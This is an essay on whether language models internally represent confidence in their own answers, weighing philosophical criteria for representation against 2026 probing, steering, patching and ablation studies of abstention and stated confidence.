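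A judgement can change with noise without involving an estimate of that noise. *Judgments of agency are affected by sensory noise without recruiting metacognitive processing* reports that noise affected people's sense of controlling an outcome. This effect could be explained by a model in which people estimate their own noise or by one in which they don't, and the researchers concluded that the judgements don't involve metacognition. Similarly, a state in a language model could closely follow the model's reliability without being an estimate of it.

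### Information, use and error

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, takes three criteria that philosophers widely accept and turns each into a test. She divides a network at a hidden state h. The layers below produce h, and the layers above turn it into an output. The criteria for h to represent a property are:

| Criterion | What it requires | Test |
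|---|---|---|
| Information | h carries information about the property | A probe predicts the property from h on new inputs |
| Use | The system uses that information for its task | Reducing the information, and changing nothing else, makes the output worse in the expected way |
| Misrepresentation | h can be wrong about the property | Correcting h, and changing nothing else, improves the output |

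For confidence, the property is whether the model's answer will be correct. Any probe that predicts this better than guessing on new questions meets the information criterion, including the famous/obscure probe.

The use criterion needs a task in which confidence matters. To name a capital, a model only has to rank the cities, which it can do without representing how likely the top one is to be right. Deciding whether to answer or say "I don't know" is a better test. Suppose a model declines 10% of the questions it would get right and 70% of those it would get wrong. Removing its confidence information should make the two rates about equal. If the model starts declining everything or writing nonsense, the researchers have probably damaged something else.

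Keeping everything else unchanged is hard, but this condition could help researchers tell whether the network or the probe computes the confidence score. In the toy calculation at the start, a hidden state stored familiarity (0.9) and difficulty (0.4), and the probe gave them weights of 3 and −2. Erasing the probe's direction from that state changes familiarity to 0.46 and difficulty to 0.69. If the model then declines more often, it may be because the name's stored familiarity has dropped. But if the network has stored its own confidence estimate along a separate direction, researchers can erase that estimate without changing familiarity or difficulty.

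Harding proposes using further probes to check that the change leaves other properties unaffected, in which case these probes should give the same results before and after it. Researchers can't check every property, and some pairs are so closely correlated that neither property can change alone. She accepts that it may then be indeterminate which of the two the state represents.

A confidence of 0.9 in a wrong answer is not necessarily an error, since one in ten answers given with that confidence should be wrong. However, Harding allows the true value of a property to be a probability. If a model gets a question right in 20% of repeated attempts, the true value is 0.2, and a state that represents it as 0.9 is in error.

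When a model gives a wrong answer about a famous person, a feature that represents fame is still accurate, even though the probe's high confidence score may be wrong. The network would misrepresent its own reliability only if its later layers treated an unreliable answer as reliable, for example by producing it without a warning.

### Does a representation need a particular task?

Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, also requires a representation to carry information and play a causal role in behaviour, but disagrees with Harding on two points. One objection is that Harding's criteria apply to one task at a time. Yetman compares a representation to a map of Toronto, which explains how its owner can get from any point in the city to any other, not just how they made one journey. By this standard, a confidence estimate should help explain several kinds of behaviour,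 such as declining a question, checking a calculation and stating a percentage. Harding's criteria would allow a state to represent confidence for trivia questions alone.

Yetman also rejects the misrepresentation criterion. A driver who holds an accurate map the wrong way round will keep getting lost. If the map is wrong about every street except the highways, a driver who stays on the highways will still arrive safely. Accurate representation is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for success. Similarly, if training had taught a model to sound most certain when it was least likely to be right, making its internal estimate of confidence more accurate could make its answers more misleading.

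This is a good reason not to require that correcting a state always improves the output. But it doesn't show that the possibility of error is unimportant, because the map is still wrong about the side streets. For confidence, asking what would count as an error helps distinguish an estimate of reliability from a feature such as fame.

### Could the state work like a belief?

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four requirements for a state that works like a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A state can meet each requirement to a greater or lesser degree. The requirements concern beliefs about the world, so they need some adjustment to apply to a model's confidence in its own answers.

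Herrmann and Levinstein would test accuracy on settled facts that the model should know, since true beliefs ought to help explain its success. But such facts are a poor test of confidence, because a state fixed at 0.95 would do well on them. A useful test of confidence must include many questions that the model gets wrong. Herrmann and Levinstein also suggest adding claims that the model couldn't know, such as that the number of stars in the Milky Way is even. A calibrated state should assign that claim a probability of about 0.5.

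Degrees of belief are coherent if they follow the rules of probability and stay the same when a sentence is reworded without changing its meaning. The scores in the table are invented. The last column is for the famous/obscure probe, which counts both cities as famous.

| Statement given to the model | Coherent scores | Famous/obscure probe |
|---|---|---|
| Canberra is the capital of Australia | 0.80 | 0.90 |
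| Australia's capital is Canberra | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Canberra is not the capital of Australia | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| Sydney is the capital of Australia | 0.20 or less | 0.90 |

The famous/obscure probe passes the rewording test, but its scores for the first statement and its negation add up to 1.80, when they should add up to 1. Researchers have to run the model on both statements to discover this. If they ran it only on the first and took 1 − 0.90 as the score for the negation, the total would be 1 whatever the probe had detected.

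Azaria and Mitchell's classifier was over 80% accurate on common facts but between 40% and 60% accurate on negated versions of them, even after Herrmann and Levinstein had trained it on other negated sentences.

But scores can be coherent without reflecting the model's beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein note that other properties of statements, such as "true and easily verifiable" or "believed by most Westerners", could produce a similar pattern. A probe that estimated whether an encyclopaedia would support a statement might also pass every test in the table.

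For confidence, the rewording test also needs an exception, because the estimate should change if the new wording makes the model's answers less reliable.

Uniformity requires that researchers can read the state the same way in every subject area. Existing confidence probes do poorly on this requirement, since many trained on trivia fail on mathematics. However, Herrmann and Levinstein call uniformity a pragmatic requirement because it mainly concerns whether the representation is useful to researchers. A network could estimate its reliability separately for trivia and for mathematics, and use both estimates, without a single direction for confidence.

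They illustrate use with a model that must choose an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple to take out in the rain. If researchers change its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" from true to false, it might choose the newspaper instead. A similar test for confidence could let the model either answer from memory or search for the answer. Lowering its confidence estimate should make it search more often without changing the answer it would give from memory.

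### Judging one's own decisions

Psychologists disagree about whether confidence needs a separate process. Fleming and Daw (2017), in *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making*, contrast two accounts. In a first-order account, the same internal state supports both the decision and the confidence in it. In a second-order account, confidence comes from a separate but connected state used to infer how well the decision process performed.

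*Metacognitive Information Theory* describes a simple second-order system with an actor, which makes the decision, and a rater, which judges it. The true answer d is either +1 or −1, and the two receive three signals:

α = d + Aε₁ (the actor's evidence)

β = α + Bε₂ (the rater's view of the actor's evidence)

γ = d + Gε₃ (the rater's own evidence)

Each ε is independent random noise with a standard deviation of 1, and A, B and G set how much noise each signal contains. The actor chooses +1 if α is positive and −1 if it is negative. The rater has access to this choice and to β and γ.

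Suppose A and G are 1, B is 0 and the actor's evidence is 0.3. The actor chooses +1, which has a 0.65 probability of being correct given that evidence. On a first-order account, this probability is the confidence. First-order confidence in a choice between two options can never fall below 0.5, because the actor always chooses the option that is more likely to be correct given its evidence. But if the rater's own evidence is −0.8, the probability that the choice is correct falls to 0.27. The rater can therefore detect a probable error that can't be detected from the actor's evidence alone.

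The probability a language model assigns to its top answer is a first-order measure of confidence, since the same numbers determine both the answer and the confidence. Fleming and Daw suggest that second-order confidence can arise when the states behind a decision and those behind confidence are separated in space or time. This separation is possible in a language model, because later layers can process the results of earlier ones, and the model can process its own answer after writing it.

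In Lu's film experiment, Llama rejected 78% of its own answers when asked. This may be second-order error detection, but a first-order account would also explain it if the model had already given another answer a higher probability. That is possible because the rejected answers came from repeated random sampling.

Seeing one's own decision may provide extra information for judging it. *Action information contributes to metacognitive decision-making* reports two experiments in which people judged their decisions more accurately when they had information about their own response, as the second-order account predicts. Kale's finding that probes are better calibrated after the answer is consistent with this, but a probe could also benefit from the extra text even if the model never evaluated the answer.

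Fleming and Daw describe second-order confidence as computationally equivalent to judging someone else's performance. A confidence probe judges the network's performance from outside. The dispute is therefore partly about whether the network also contains a mechanism that judges its performance.

### Barometers and patients

People use a barometer to predict rain, but it measures only air pressure. If the pressure falls and the day stays dry, the barometer has still measured the pressure correctly, and only the person who expected rain was wrong.

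Suppose an engineer connects the barometer to a motor that closes greenhouse windows when the pressure falls. The reading is the same as before, but the system now uses it to keep out rain, so closing the windows on a dry day is an error relative to that task. This fits the philosopher Nicholas Shea's account, in which representations are internal states that correlate or correspond with something in the world and take part in processes that serve a task.

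A state can predict an outcome and affect behaviour without functioning as a prediction of that outcome. For example, a patient's high temperature can make them sweat, and a doctor may also use it to predict recovery. But the body uses temperature to control heat, not to forecast how the illness will end.

The familiarity of a name may play a similar role in a language model. The network could use it to retrieve facts about a person, and a probe could use it to predict errors. Removing the familiarity signal would then make the answers worse even if the model had no estimate of its own reliability. Yetman makes a related point that someone could use the map of Toronto to soak up spilled milk without using it as a map. To show that a network uses a state as a confidence estimate, researchers need to find that the state affects behaviour that should depend on confidence.

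### Later layers can do what a probe does

*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2024) discusses a language model trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Probes on its hidden states identified the contents of each square with an error rate of 1.7%. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that a sophisticated probe could, in principle, recover the moves from the hidden states, learn the rules from its own training and compute the board itself, even if the model had never represented the board.

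A confidence probe could combine familiarity and difficulty itself, but a later layer of the network could also add the same two features with the same weights. If that layer then uses the result to determine whether the model answers or declines, the network has computed something much like a confidence estimate. The arithmetic is the same in both cases, so the distinction depends on whether the network or an outside probe does it and on what the result affects, not on how simple the arithmetic is.

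Harding treats probes as stand-ins for the ways later layers could decode a hidden state. But a linear probe can succeed even if no later layer computes the same sum.

Even a layer that affects whether the model declines to answer might not hold a general estimate of the model's uncertainty. It could weight familiarity at 3 and difficulty at −2 to determine whether the model answers, while another layer weights them at 1 and −4 to determine whether the model checks its work. Each weighting would be useful for its own task, but the two would rank answers differently by risk.

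Lippl and colleagues argue that behaviour on a single task often can't distinguish such rules from a representation of probability. The more tasks a single probability distribution can explain, the fewer such rules remain plausible. For a language model, researchers could test whether one state predicts when the model declines, searches or checks, and whether changing that state changes all three behaviours.

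### Copying the inputs

Neuroscientists have had a similar dispute about networks that combine uncertain signals. In *Efficient Probabilistic Inference in Generic Neural Networks Trained with Non-Probabilistic Feedback* (2016), Orhan and Ma trained a network to estimate a quantity from two noisy cues. They then froze its hidden layer and fed its output into a larger network that also received a third cue. To combine all three cues properly, the larger network needed information about the reliability of the first two. It combined them with little loss of information, which Orhan and Ma took as evidence that the hidden layer encoded the uncertainty.

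Kalburge and Lengyel (2025) show in *When sufficiency is insufficient* that this test can't support that conclusion. A "copycat" network that passes the first two cues through unchanged would do equally well, because the larger network could work out the uncertainty from the cues. They call the mistaken inference the "readout fallacy".

They propose that a probabilistic representation r should retain what matters for the estimate and discard the rest of the input X. If z is the quantity to estimate, the ideal representation is the one that

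minimises I(X; r), provided that I(z; X | r) ≤ α

I(X; r) is the information about the input that remains in r. The condition requires that, once r is known, the input adds at most a small amount α of information about z.

These amounts are hard to calculate for neural networks, so Kalburge and Lengyel used probes to approximate them. They trained one probe to recover the full probability distribution over z from the hidden layer, and another to recover the inputs. They used small networks and simple tasks for which the correct distribution can be calculated exactly. In the tasks with two fixed inputs, the first probe recovered the distribution well. But the second probe recovered the inputs about as well as it did from the copycat, so the networks had mostly rearranged their inputs instead of reducing them to a probability distribution.

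They also trained networks to track a changing quantity through a series of 40 noisy measurements. Even with only five hidden units, the networks estimated the quantity well, but they encoded its uncertainty no better than a system that merely stored recent measurements. Good performance under uncertainty therefore doesn't prove that a network represents the uncertainty.

A language model needs the names and facts in a question to answer it, so it would be unreasonable to require its entire hidden state to discard everything except confidence. Kalburge and Lengyel apply their strict requirement only to specific circuits. They also define a weaker form of representation, in which a simple linear readout can recover the distribution while other information remains elsewhere.

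This weaker form is not enough to tell whether a probe reads confidence or computes it, because the linear readout may itself combine the information. In one of Kalburge and Lengyel's tasks, a linear readout could also recover the distribution from the copycat's hidden layer.

A small component that represents the model's confidence without the reasons for it would be better evidence. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of being right on each of two questions, one because it involves an unfamiliar name and the other because it requires a long calculation. A component that represents only confidence should have the same output for both. If researchers can predict the 30% from that output but can't tell which reason applies, the network has probably combined the reasons itself. A component that fails this test could still contain a confidence estimate, stored along with the reasons for it.

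### Is decodability enough?

A sceptic might reply that none of this matters for predicting errors, because saying that the model "represents" its uncertainty won't make a probe's scores any better at identifying which answers to check. Herrmann and Levinstein partly agree. They say that people can sometimes trust an AI system without looking inside it if its uncertainty estimates are robust and reliable.

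The reply is right about that use of a probe, and it is a useful warning against treating representation as something beyond what experiments could reveal. Once researchers know what information a state carries, what uses it and what happens when it changes, any remaining disagreement may be mostly about the word "representation".

We can't tell from a probe's ability to predict errors whether the model's own confidence affects its decision to answer, whether changing an internal estimate would make the model more cautious, or whether it gave an answer despite an internal estimate that the answer was unreliable. A sceptic can ask these questions without using the word "represent", but answering any of them still requires evidence about the network as well as the probe.

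Suppose a developer has two models, each with a probe whose AUROC is 0.85, and tells both to decline questions when they are unsure. The first model has an internal estimate of its uncertainty that affects whether it answers, so it mostly declines questions it would get wrong. The second has no such estimate, and the instruction makes it decline more questions of every kind. The developer could still use the second model's probe to filter its answers, but couldn't have predicted from the probe's AUROC that the instruction would fail.

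## Does the model use what the probe reads?

Probes can detect information that has no effect on a model's behaviour. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2021), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, found that probes could decode linguistic properties from networks whose task didn't require them. In *Amnesic Probing* (2021), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues removed such properties from a language model's hidden states and measured how much its word predictions changed. They found that a probe's accuracy was a poor guide to how much the model depended on the property.

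The same could be true of a confidence probe. Several experiments published in 2026 changed hidden states during a run to test for the kind of use Harding's criterion requires. They give good evidence that language models use some internal signal of confidence, but it is much less clear that a correctness probe reads the same signal.

### Four ways to change a hidden state

| Intervention | What researchers do during a run | What an effect suggests |
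|---|---|---|
| Steering | Add a direction v to the hidden state, giving h + αv, where α sets the strength | Later layers respond to changes along v |
| Ablation | Remove a direction from the hidden state, or replace the whole state with an average one | The behaviour normally depends on what they removed |
| Patching | Damage the input, then restore the original hidden state at one layer and token | The restored state holds enough to bring the behaviour back |
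| Swapping | Replace the hidden state with one from a different question | The behaviour follows something in the other question's state |

Steering and patching test whether a state is enough to produce a behaviour, while ablation tests whether the behaviour needs that state. The results can differ because a model may respond to strong steering along a direction that hardly varies in normal use, and it may still produce the behaviour after a state it normally uses is ablated.

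### Confidence and the decision to abstain

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, tested whether confidence affects a model's choice between answering and abstaining. They turned SimpleQA questions into multiple-choice questions and ran the experiment in four phases:

1. The model chose one of four answers, with no option to abstain. Its confidence was the probability it gave to the chosen answer, rescaled to improve calibration.
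2. The model saw the same questions with a fifth option, which meant abstaining.
3. The researchers steered the model's hidden states while it chose among the five options.
4. They told the model to abstain whenever its confidence was below a stated threshold, which they varied from 0% to 100%.

In the second phase, GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions. An increase of 0.1 in its confidence from the first phase predicted a drop of about 12 percentage points in the chance of abstaining. Confidence had about ten times the effect of any other predictor in a regression that also included the question's difficulty, how well retrieved reference texts matched the question, and numerical features of its wording and topic.

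Difficulty here is GPT-4o's own accuracy over 20 attempts with the answers in different orders. Confidence therefore predicted abstention better than the model's actual record on the question did, as we would expect if the model used its confidence. But confidence alone was far from a complete predictor, with a pseudo-R² of 0.11 on a scale where 1 is a perfect fit. Abstaining also did little to filter out errors. GPT-4o was right on 69.1% of the questions it chose to answer, compared with 63.7% when it had to answer all of them.

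The steering experiment used Gemma 3 27B, whose hidden states are open to researchers. For each question, they calculated a margin:

m = (probability of the best real answer) − (probability of abstaining)

They took 25 high-margin and 25 low-margin questions that Gemma had answered correctly. The steering direction was the difference between the two groups' average hidden states at the last token before the answer. They then added or subtracted this direction on 500 other questions. Gemma abstained on 28.2% of these without steering, on 66.5% with the strongest steering towards low confidence, and on 7.0% with the strongest steering towards high confidence.

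They studied the cause of the effect with mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate variable. They attributed 67.1% of the effect to a shift in confidence between abstaining and the real answers, and 26.2% to a change in the rule that turns confidence into a choice.

In the fourth phase, GPT-4o abstained more often as the threshold rose, and its confidence from the first phase mattered about as much as the threshold did. But it applied the instruction loosely. When its confidence was 80%, it had an even chance of abstaining at a threshold of only about 46%. Gemma hardly abstained under the original wording until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers tried 20 paraphrases and kept the one that made Gemma abstain most often at the highest threshold. Gemma can therefore apply a confidence threshold, but whether it does depends on the wording.

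### The outcome inside the explanation

The figure of 67.1% is less informative than it looks, because the intermediate variable partly contains the outcome. Gemma always chose the most probable option, so it abstained when the probability of abstaining was higher than that of every real answer, which is when m was negative. The variable that supposedly explains the choice is the change in m:

shift in confidence = (m with steering) − (m without steering)

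Without steering, the best real answer had an average probability of 0.37 and abstaining had 0.25, a margin of 0.12. If steering lowers the margin by 0.20 on a question with that margin, the new margin is −0.08 and the model abstains, whatever the steering did inside the network. A direction that only made the digit 5 more likely would also produce a large "shift in confidence", because 5 was the option for abstaining.

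The steering direction has a similar problem, because it may represent confidence, readiness to abstain (option 5), or some of each. In the high-margin group, the best answer had an average probability of 0.64 and abstaining had 0.12. In the low-margin group, the figures were 0.29 and 0.27. The average margin was 0.50 larger in the high-margin group, and 0.15 of that came from the lower probability of abstaining.

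This criticism doesn't apply to the second-phase result, because the researchers measured confidence before abstaining was an option. The criticism weakens the steering result but doesn't overturn it. A direction in the hidden state just before the answer has a large effect on whether Gemma abstains. That direction can't simply be the difference between right and wrong answers, because Gemma had answered all 50 questions correctly.

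A later experiment avoids the problem with the steering direction. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), Gemma 4 31B answered each question and stated its confidence before any prompt mentioned abstaining. The steering direction was the average hidden state from this stage for 100 answers with high stated confidence minus the average for 100 with low stated confidence, so it was not computed from the probability of abstaining.

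Kumaran then removed the part of this direction that overlapped with a similar direction based on the probability of the chosen answer. In a separate prompt, the model saw its answer and chose whether to give it to a user or say "I don't know". Pushing the hidden state towards low stated confidence at that point made the model abstain more often. Pushing it towards high stated confidence had a smaller effect, perhaps because the model abstained only about 15% of the time to begin with.

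This is better evidence that a state related to confidence affects abstention, though it comes from 200 test questions and one model. Kumaran didn't repeat this test on Gemma 3, because the two directions there were too similar to separate (cosine of about 0.80).

### Where stated confidence comes from

A model could work out the confidence it states only when asked, or it could compute an assessment earlier and retrieve it when asked. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) tested both possibilities in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, mainly with Gemma 3 27B on TriviaQA. Their prompt contained a question, the model's answer, a line break, instructions for rating confidence and a final colon, after which the model gave its rating. The hidden state at the line break can reflect the question and the answer but not the request for a rating, because it cannot draw on later tokens.

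Steering at the line break still changed the rating. It worked best at layers 21 to 25, while steering at the final colon worked best at layers 30 to 35. Steering at the token just after the line break had no effect. This pattern fits the idea that the model stores an assessment at the line break and fetches it later.

Patching gave a similar result. When the researchers replaced the answer's tokens with average activations, the stated confidence on high-confidence questions fell to the lowest category. Restoring the original hidden state only at the line break raised the stated confidence part of the way back.

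They also blocked attention, which lets a token's hidden state draw on those of earlier tokens. This experiment used a shorter prompt that asked for a digit from 0 to 9.

| What they blocked | Ratings that changed |
|---|---|
| Final colon from the question and answer | about 10% |
| Final colon from the token after the line break (control) | about 10% |
| Final colon from the line break | about 21% |
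| Line break from the answer | about 20% |

Blocking the line break from the answer had the largest effect at layers 22 to 28, and blocking the colon from the line break had the largest effect at layers 30 to 36. Information about confidence therefore seems to move from the answer to the line break and then to the colon. The model doesn't appear to reassess the answer when it gives the rating.

### What a swap can rule out

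These results would all be possible even if the hidden state at the line break represented only the content of the answer, such as "Lake Victoria". Later layers might be able to compute a confidence rating from that content, and damaging the hidden state would then disturb the rating.

To test this, Kumaran and colleagues took the hidden state at the line break from one question, the donor, and put it in the same place during a run on another question, the recipient. The recipient question and its answer stayed the same. The donor and recipient had different levels of confidence in some runs and the same level in others, which served as controls.

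Low-confidence donors lowered the ratings of high-confidence recipients, and high-confidence donors raised the ratings of low-confidence recipients. Both effects were larger than the disturbance in the control swaps. If the line break held only content, information about a lake would be out of place in a question about a composer, whatever the donor's confidence. The rating might become erratic, but it should not move in a consistent direction. Something in the donor's state therefore affects confidence in a way that carries over to an unrelated question.

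That is strong evidence against mere content, but it does not show that the hidden state contains a finished confidence value. A swap transfers the whole state, including general features such as how familiar a name is. If low-confidence donors tended to involve unfamiliar names, later layers could combine "unfamiliar" with other features to produce a low rating for the recipient. The rating would move in the donor's direction even though no single confidence value had been stored at the line break.

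The researchers also trained linear probes on the state at the line break. These explained 38% of the variation in stated confidence, while six measures based on the probabilities of the answer's tokens together explained 10%. The state evidently contains information about the stated confidence beyond how probable the answer's tokens were.

Those probes learned to predict stated confidence. Kumaran and colleagues also trained probes on correctness labels, and these could predict correctness even from tokens where steering had no effect on the rating. Ravichander and Elazar warned about this situation, where the hidden state contains the information but changing the state at that point makes no difference.

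The position matters because many probes in this literature, including those of Moreno Cencerrado and Di Cicco, are trained on hidden states from before the answer. Steering, patching and ablation at the last token before the answer all failed to change Gemma's stated confidence, but steering at the corresponding token in the abstention experiment had a large effect on abstention. A hidden state can evidently affect whether a model answers without affecting the confidence it later reports.

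### Nearly perpendicular directions

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, compared two linear probes. One predicted how often a model got a question right over 50 attempts, and the other predicted the confidence it stated. In Qwen2.5-7B, the two probes' weights were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine below 0.04 at every layer. The weights should point in similar directions if stated confidence comes from the quantity that the correctness probe reads. Miao and Ungar conclude that the model has information about when it is likely to be wrong, but its stated confidence doesn't reflect it.

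In thousands of dimensions, though, almost any two unrelated directions are close to perpendicular. The cosine between two random directions in d dimensions is typically about

1/√d

Qwen2.5-7B's hidden states have 3,584 numbers, so the cosine between two random directions is typically 0.017 in size, and about 95% of random pairs fall between −0.033 and 0.033. A cosine below 0.04 therefore means that the two probes' directions are about as unrelated as a random pair. It doesn't mean that the network keeps the two kinds of information apart. Noise in the probes' weights can also make their directions less alike than their scores, as Ying and colleagues found with truth probes.

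Miao and Ungar anticipated part of this objection and compared sets of ten directions for each quantity. The average angle between the sets was 76 to 80 degrees, depending on the layer, compared with about 79 for random sets. Perpendicular directions can still produce related scores if the features along them tend to occur together, as when familiar names mostly appear in easy questions. Miao and Ungar also checked for this, and even the best-matched combinations of the two sets had correlations between 0.23 and 0.36 at most layers, with a maximum of 0.40. The two kinds of information therefore seem to be weakly related.

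The result also depends on how researchers find the directions. Miao and Ungar computed the directions from differences between averages instead of fitted weights. With prompts that asked only for confidence, the cosine reached 0.26, far outside the range for random directions. With prompts that asked the model to rate its confidence and solve the problem together, it fell to −0.63. A single fixed relationship between accuracy and stated confidence would not change sign with the prompt.

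They then steered along a direction for stated confidence. On mathematics problems, this moved Mistral-7B's average stated confidence from 64.7% down to 23.1% or up to 99.0%. They had found the direction by adding notes to the prompt, such as an instruction to assume that the model was probably wrong, and comparing hidden states from runs in which the model gave the same question high and low confidence ratings. Using the same question removes the influence of its difficulty, but the direction may partly represent compliance with the notes. If so, steering along it would change the stated confidence without changing any assessment behind it.

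### The untested direction

A direction for stated confidence can affect behaviour even if the model makes no use of what a correctness probe reads. If the probe has weights w, steering along v changes the sum behind its score to

w·(h + αv) = w·h + α(w·v)

When w and v are perpendicular, w·v is 0, so steering of any strength leaves the probe's score at that layer unchanged. Miao and Ungar found that the directions of their stated-confidence and correctness probes are nearly perpendicular. Steering along a direction like the stated-confidence probe's would therefore barely change the correctness probe's score, and it would test a different part of the hidden state from the one the correctness probe reads.

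The experiments described above show that models use confidence, but they don't show that models use what a probe trained on correctness labels reads. They take their steering directions from the probabilities that the model gives to its options or from the confidence it states, and none of them steers along the direction of such a probe. Tran, who followed a frozen correctness probe through conversations, likewise notes that he didn't intervene on it and that the causal results of other studies concern different readouts.

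Kumaran's experiment with Gemma 4 comes closest to linking what a probe reads to what the model uses. He trained two linear probes on the hidden state just after the answer, before the model had seen the abstention prompt. The probe that predicted whether the answer was correct had an AUROC of 0.66, and the one that predicted whether the model would later abstain had an AUROC of 0.94. At the layer where abstention was easiest to predict, the two probes' directions were nearly orthogonal, with a cosine of −0.01.

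Stated confidence also predicted abstention better than correctness, with an AUROC on average 0.16 higher over 46 comparisons covering eight models. Kumaran notes that this gap alone proves little. If a model abstains whenever its estimated chance of being right is below some threshold, that estimate will predict abstention better than correctness, even if it is purely an estimate of correctness.

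Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that the probability of the chosen answer could explain. In the four models that answered without reasoning first, the remainder still predicted abstention (median AUROC 0.64) but predicted correctness no better than guessing (median AUROC 0.49). He concludes that stated confidence mainly reflects a readiness to stand by the answer.

These results suggest that the state that governs abstention is largely different from what a correctness probe finds. They aren't conclusive, because the correctness probe had only a weak signal to find and, for the reasons above, a near-zero cosine is weak evidence. Lu's experiment is also evidence against this interpretation, since a direction fitted on correctness labels followed the model's assessment of its own answers. Lu used differences between averages, while Kumaran used logistic regression, and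 Miao and Ungar's figures show how much that choice can matter.

The abstention study in *Nature Machine Intelligence* has a similar result for the last token before the answer, where a correctness probe had an AUROC of 0.59. After the researchers accounted for the model's stated confidence and the probability of its answer, the remaining correctness signal predicted abstention with an AUROC of 0.51. Gemma apparently didn't use anything extra that the probe detected, but the probe can't have detected much, since it was barely better than guessing.

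### Connecting the probe from outside

Researchers can also make a correctness probe affect behaviour by feeding its score back into the model. Miao and Ungar used their accuracy probe to predict how likely Mistral-7B was to solve each mathematics problem, then steered the model's stated confidence towards that prediction. The ECE of the stated confidence fell from 0.351 to 0.033.

In *Calibrating Overconfidence Without Sacrificing Confidence*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-4B solve mathematics problems and then write "yes" or "no" to indicate whether it was confident. It wrote "yes" 97.5% of the time. A probe at layer 18 detected which of these confident answers were likely to be wrong, and its score controlled how strongly the researchers rescaled parts of layers 19 to 22. This changed 82.2% of the "yes" reports on wrong answers to "no", along with 10.8% of those on correct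 answers.

In both methods, the researchers' code connects the probe's score to the behaviour, so the methods' success doesn't show that the unmodified model makes this connection. If anything, the Qwen result suggests it doesn't. The AUROC of the model's own probability of saying "yes" rose from 0.665 to 0.903 with the intervention. The hidden state at layer 18 contained information about which answers were wrong, but the model made little use of it when reporting its confidence. It might still use that information for something else, such as deciding to check a calculation.

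### Removing the probe's direction

A direct test would remove the probe's direction during a run and see what changes. The calculation is

h′ = h − [(w·h)/(w·w)] w

which makes w·h′ equal to 0 for every question, so the probe gives them all the same score. Other directions may still predict correctness, because a trained probe rarely uses all the available information. Elazar and colleagues dealt with this by training a new probe on what was left, removing its direction as well, and repeating until a linear probe could no longer find the property. They also removed the same number of random directions, to measure how much damage comes from removing anything at all.

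Miao and Ungar carried out part of this test. After they removed ten directions for accuracy, a new probe could no longer predict accuracy from the hidden states, while a probe for stated confidence kept 96% to 99% of its success. But they removed the directions from saved hidden states, not while the model was running, so the experiment doesn't show whether the model would have answered, abstained or rated its confidence differently.

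Patel and colleagues removed incorrectness features while the model was running, and this mostly had little effect on accuracy. But those features came from a sparse autoencoder rather than a correctness probe, and a confidence estimate should affect some other behaviour more than accuracy.

The table shows how researchers might interpret the results of a full test on the invented model from earlier, which declines 10% of the questions it would get right and 70% of those it would get wrong. Suppose it gets 60% of all questions right.

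| After removing the probe's direction | Declined, would be right | Declined, would be wrong | Possible explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 10% | 70% | The model doesn't use the direction, or it has the same information elsewhere |
| The difference disappears | 34% | 34% | Declining depends on the direction |
| The model declines almost everything | 90% | 95% | The removal damaged something else |

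In the second row, the model still declines 34% of questions overall, but it no longer declines the right ones.

### Why a null result may mislead

A model can keep the same information in several places, so removing it from one of them may change nothing. In Kumaran and colleagues' study of verbal confidence, blocking the final colon from attending to the line break changed about 21% of ratings with a short prompt but had no effect with the original, longer one. The original prompt had more than a hundred tokens between the line break and the colon, and the researchers think the information reached the colon through those tokens. If they had tested only the original prompt, they might have concluded that the line break didn't matter.

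The same difficulty arose with Magistral Small, a model that reasons in writing before it answers. Patching and swapping both pointed to the line break, but replacing the hidden state there with an average one had little effect, apparently because the tokens of the written reasoning also carried information about confidence.

Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, studied whether a model can recognise that its answer is wrong. When they corrupted the information about the answer, putting back the original hidden state at the line break restored this ability. Ablating the line break and the last token of the answer together showed that the two share the signal. Removing a probe's direction from only one of these tokens could therefore have no effect even if the model relied on that direction.

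Researchers can reduce this risk by removing the direction at every token and at several layers. But the more they remove, the more likely they are to damage something unrelated.

### Why a positive result may mislead

A change in behaviour may also be a side effect, as in the earlier example where erasing the probe's direction changed the stored familiarity and difficulty. Researchers could check whether erasing the direction changes the model's answers when it isn't allowed to decline. If the answers get worse, the erasure has probably damaged the model's recall of the person in the question.

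Interventions can also produce hidden states that never occur in normal use, and a model's behaviour in such a state reveals little about how it usually works. Kumaran and colleagues checked for this in the verbal confidence study and found that their changes were no larger than the natural differences between questions. The changes were also about the same size at the line break as at the next token, where the interventions had no effect. General disruption is therefore an unlikely explanation for their results, but the direction they changed could still represent something other than confidence.

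With the famous/obscure probe, for example, a model might decline questions about obscure people because it recognises that the names are unfamiliar, without estimating its chance of being right. Adding the probe's direction would then make the model answer more often, and removing it would make the model decline indiscriminately, just as if the direction represented confidence. To distinguish the two explanations, researchers would need questions that the model is likely to get wrong even though the person is famous, such as questions about obscure details of very famous people's lives. If the model declines those questions, and removing the probe's direction stops it from doing so, the model can't have been using fame to decide.
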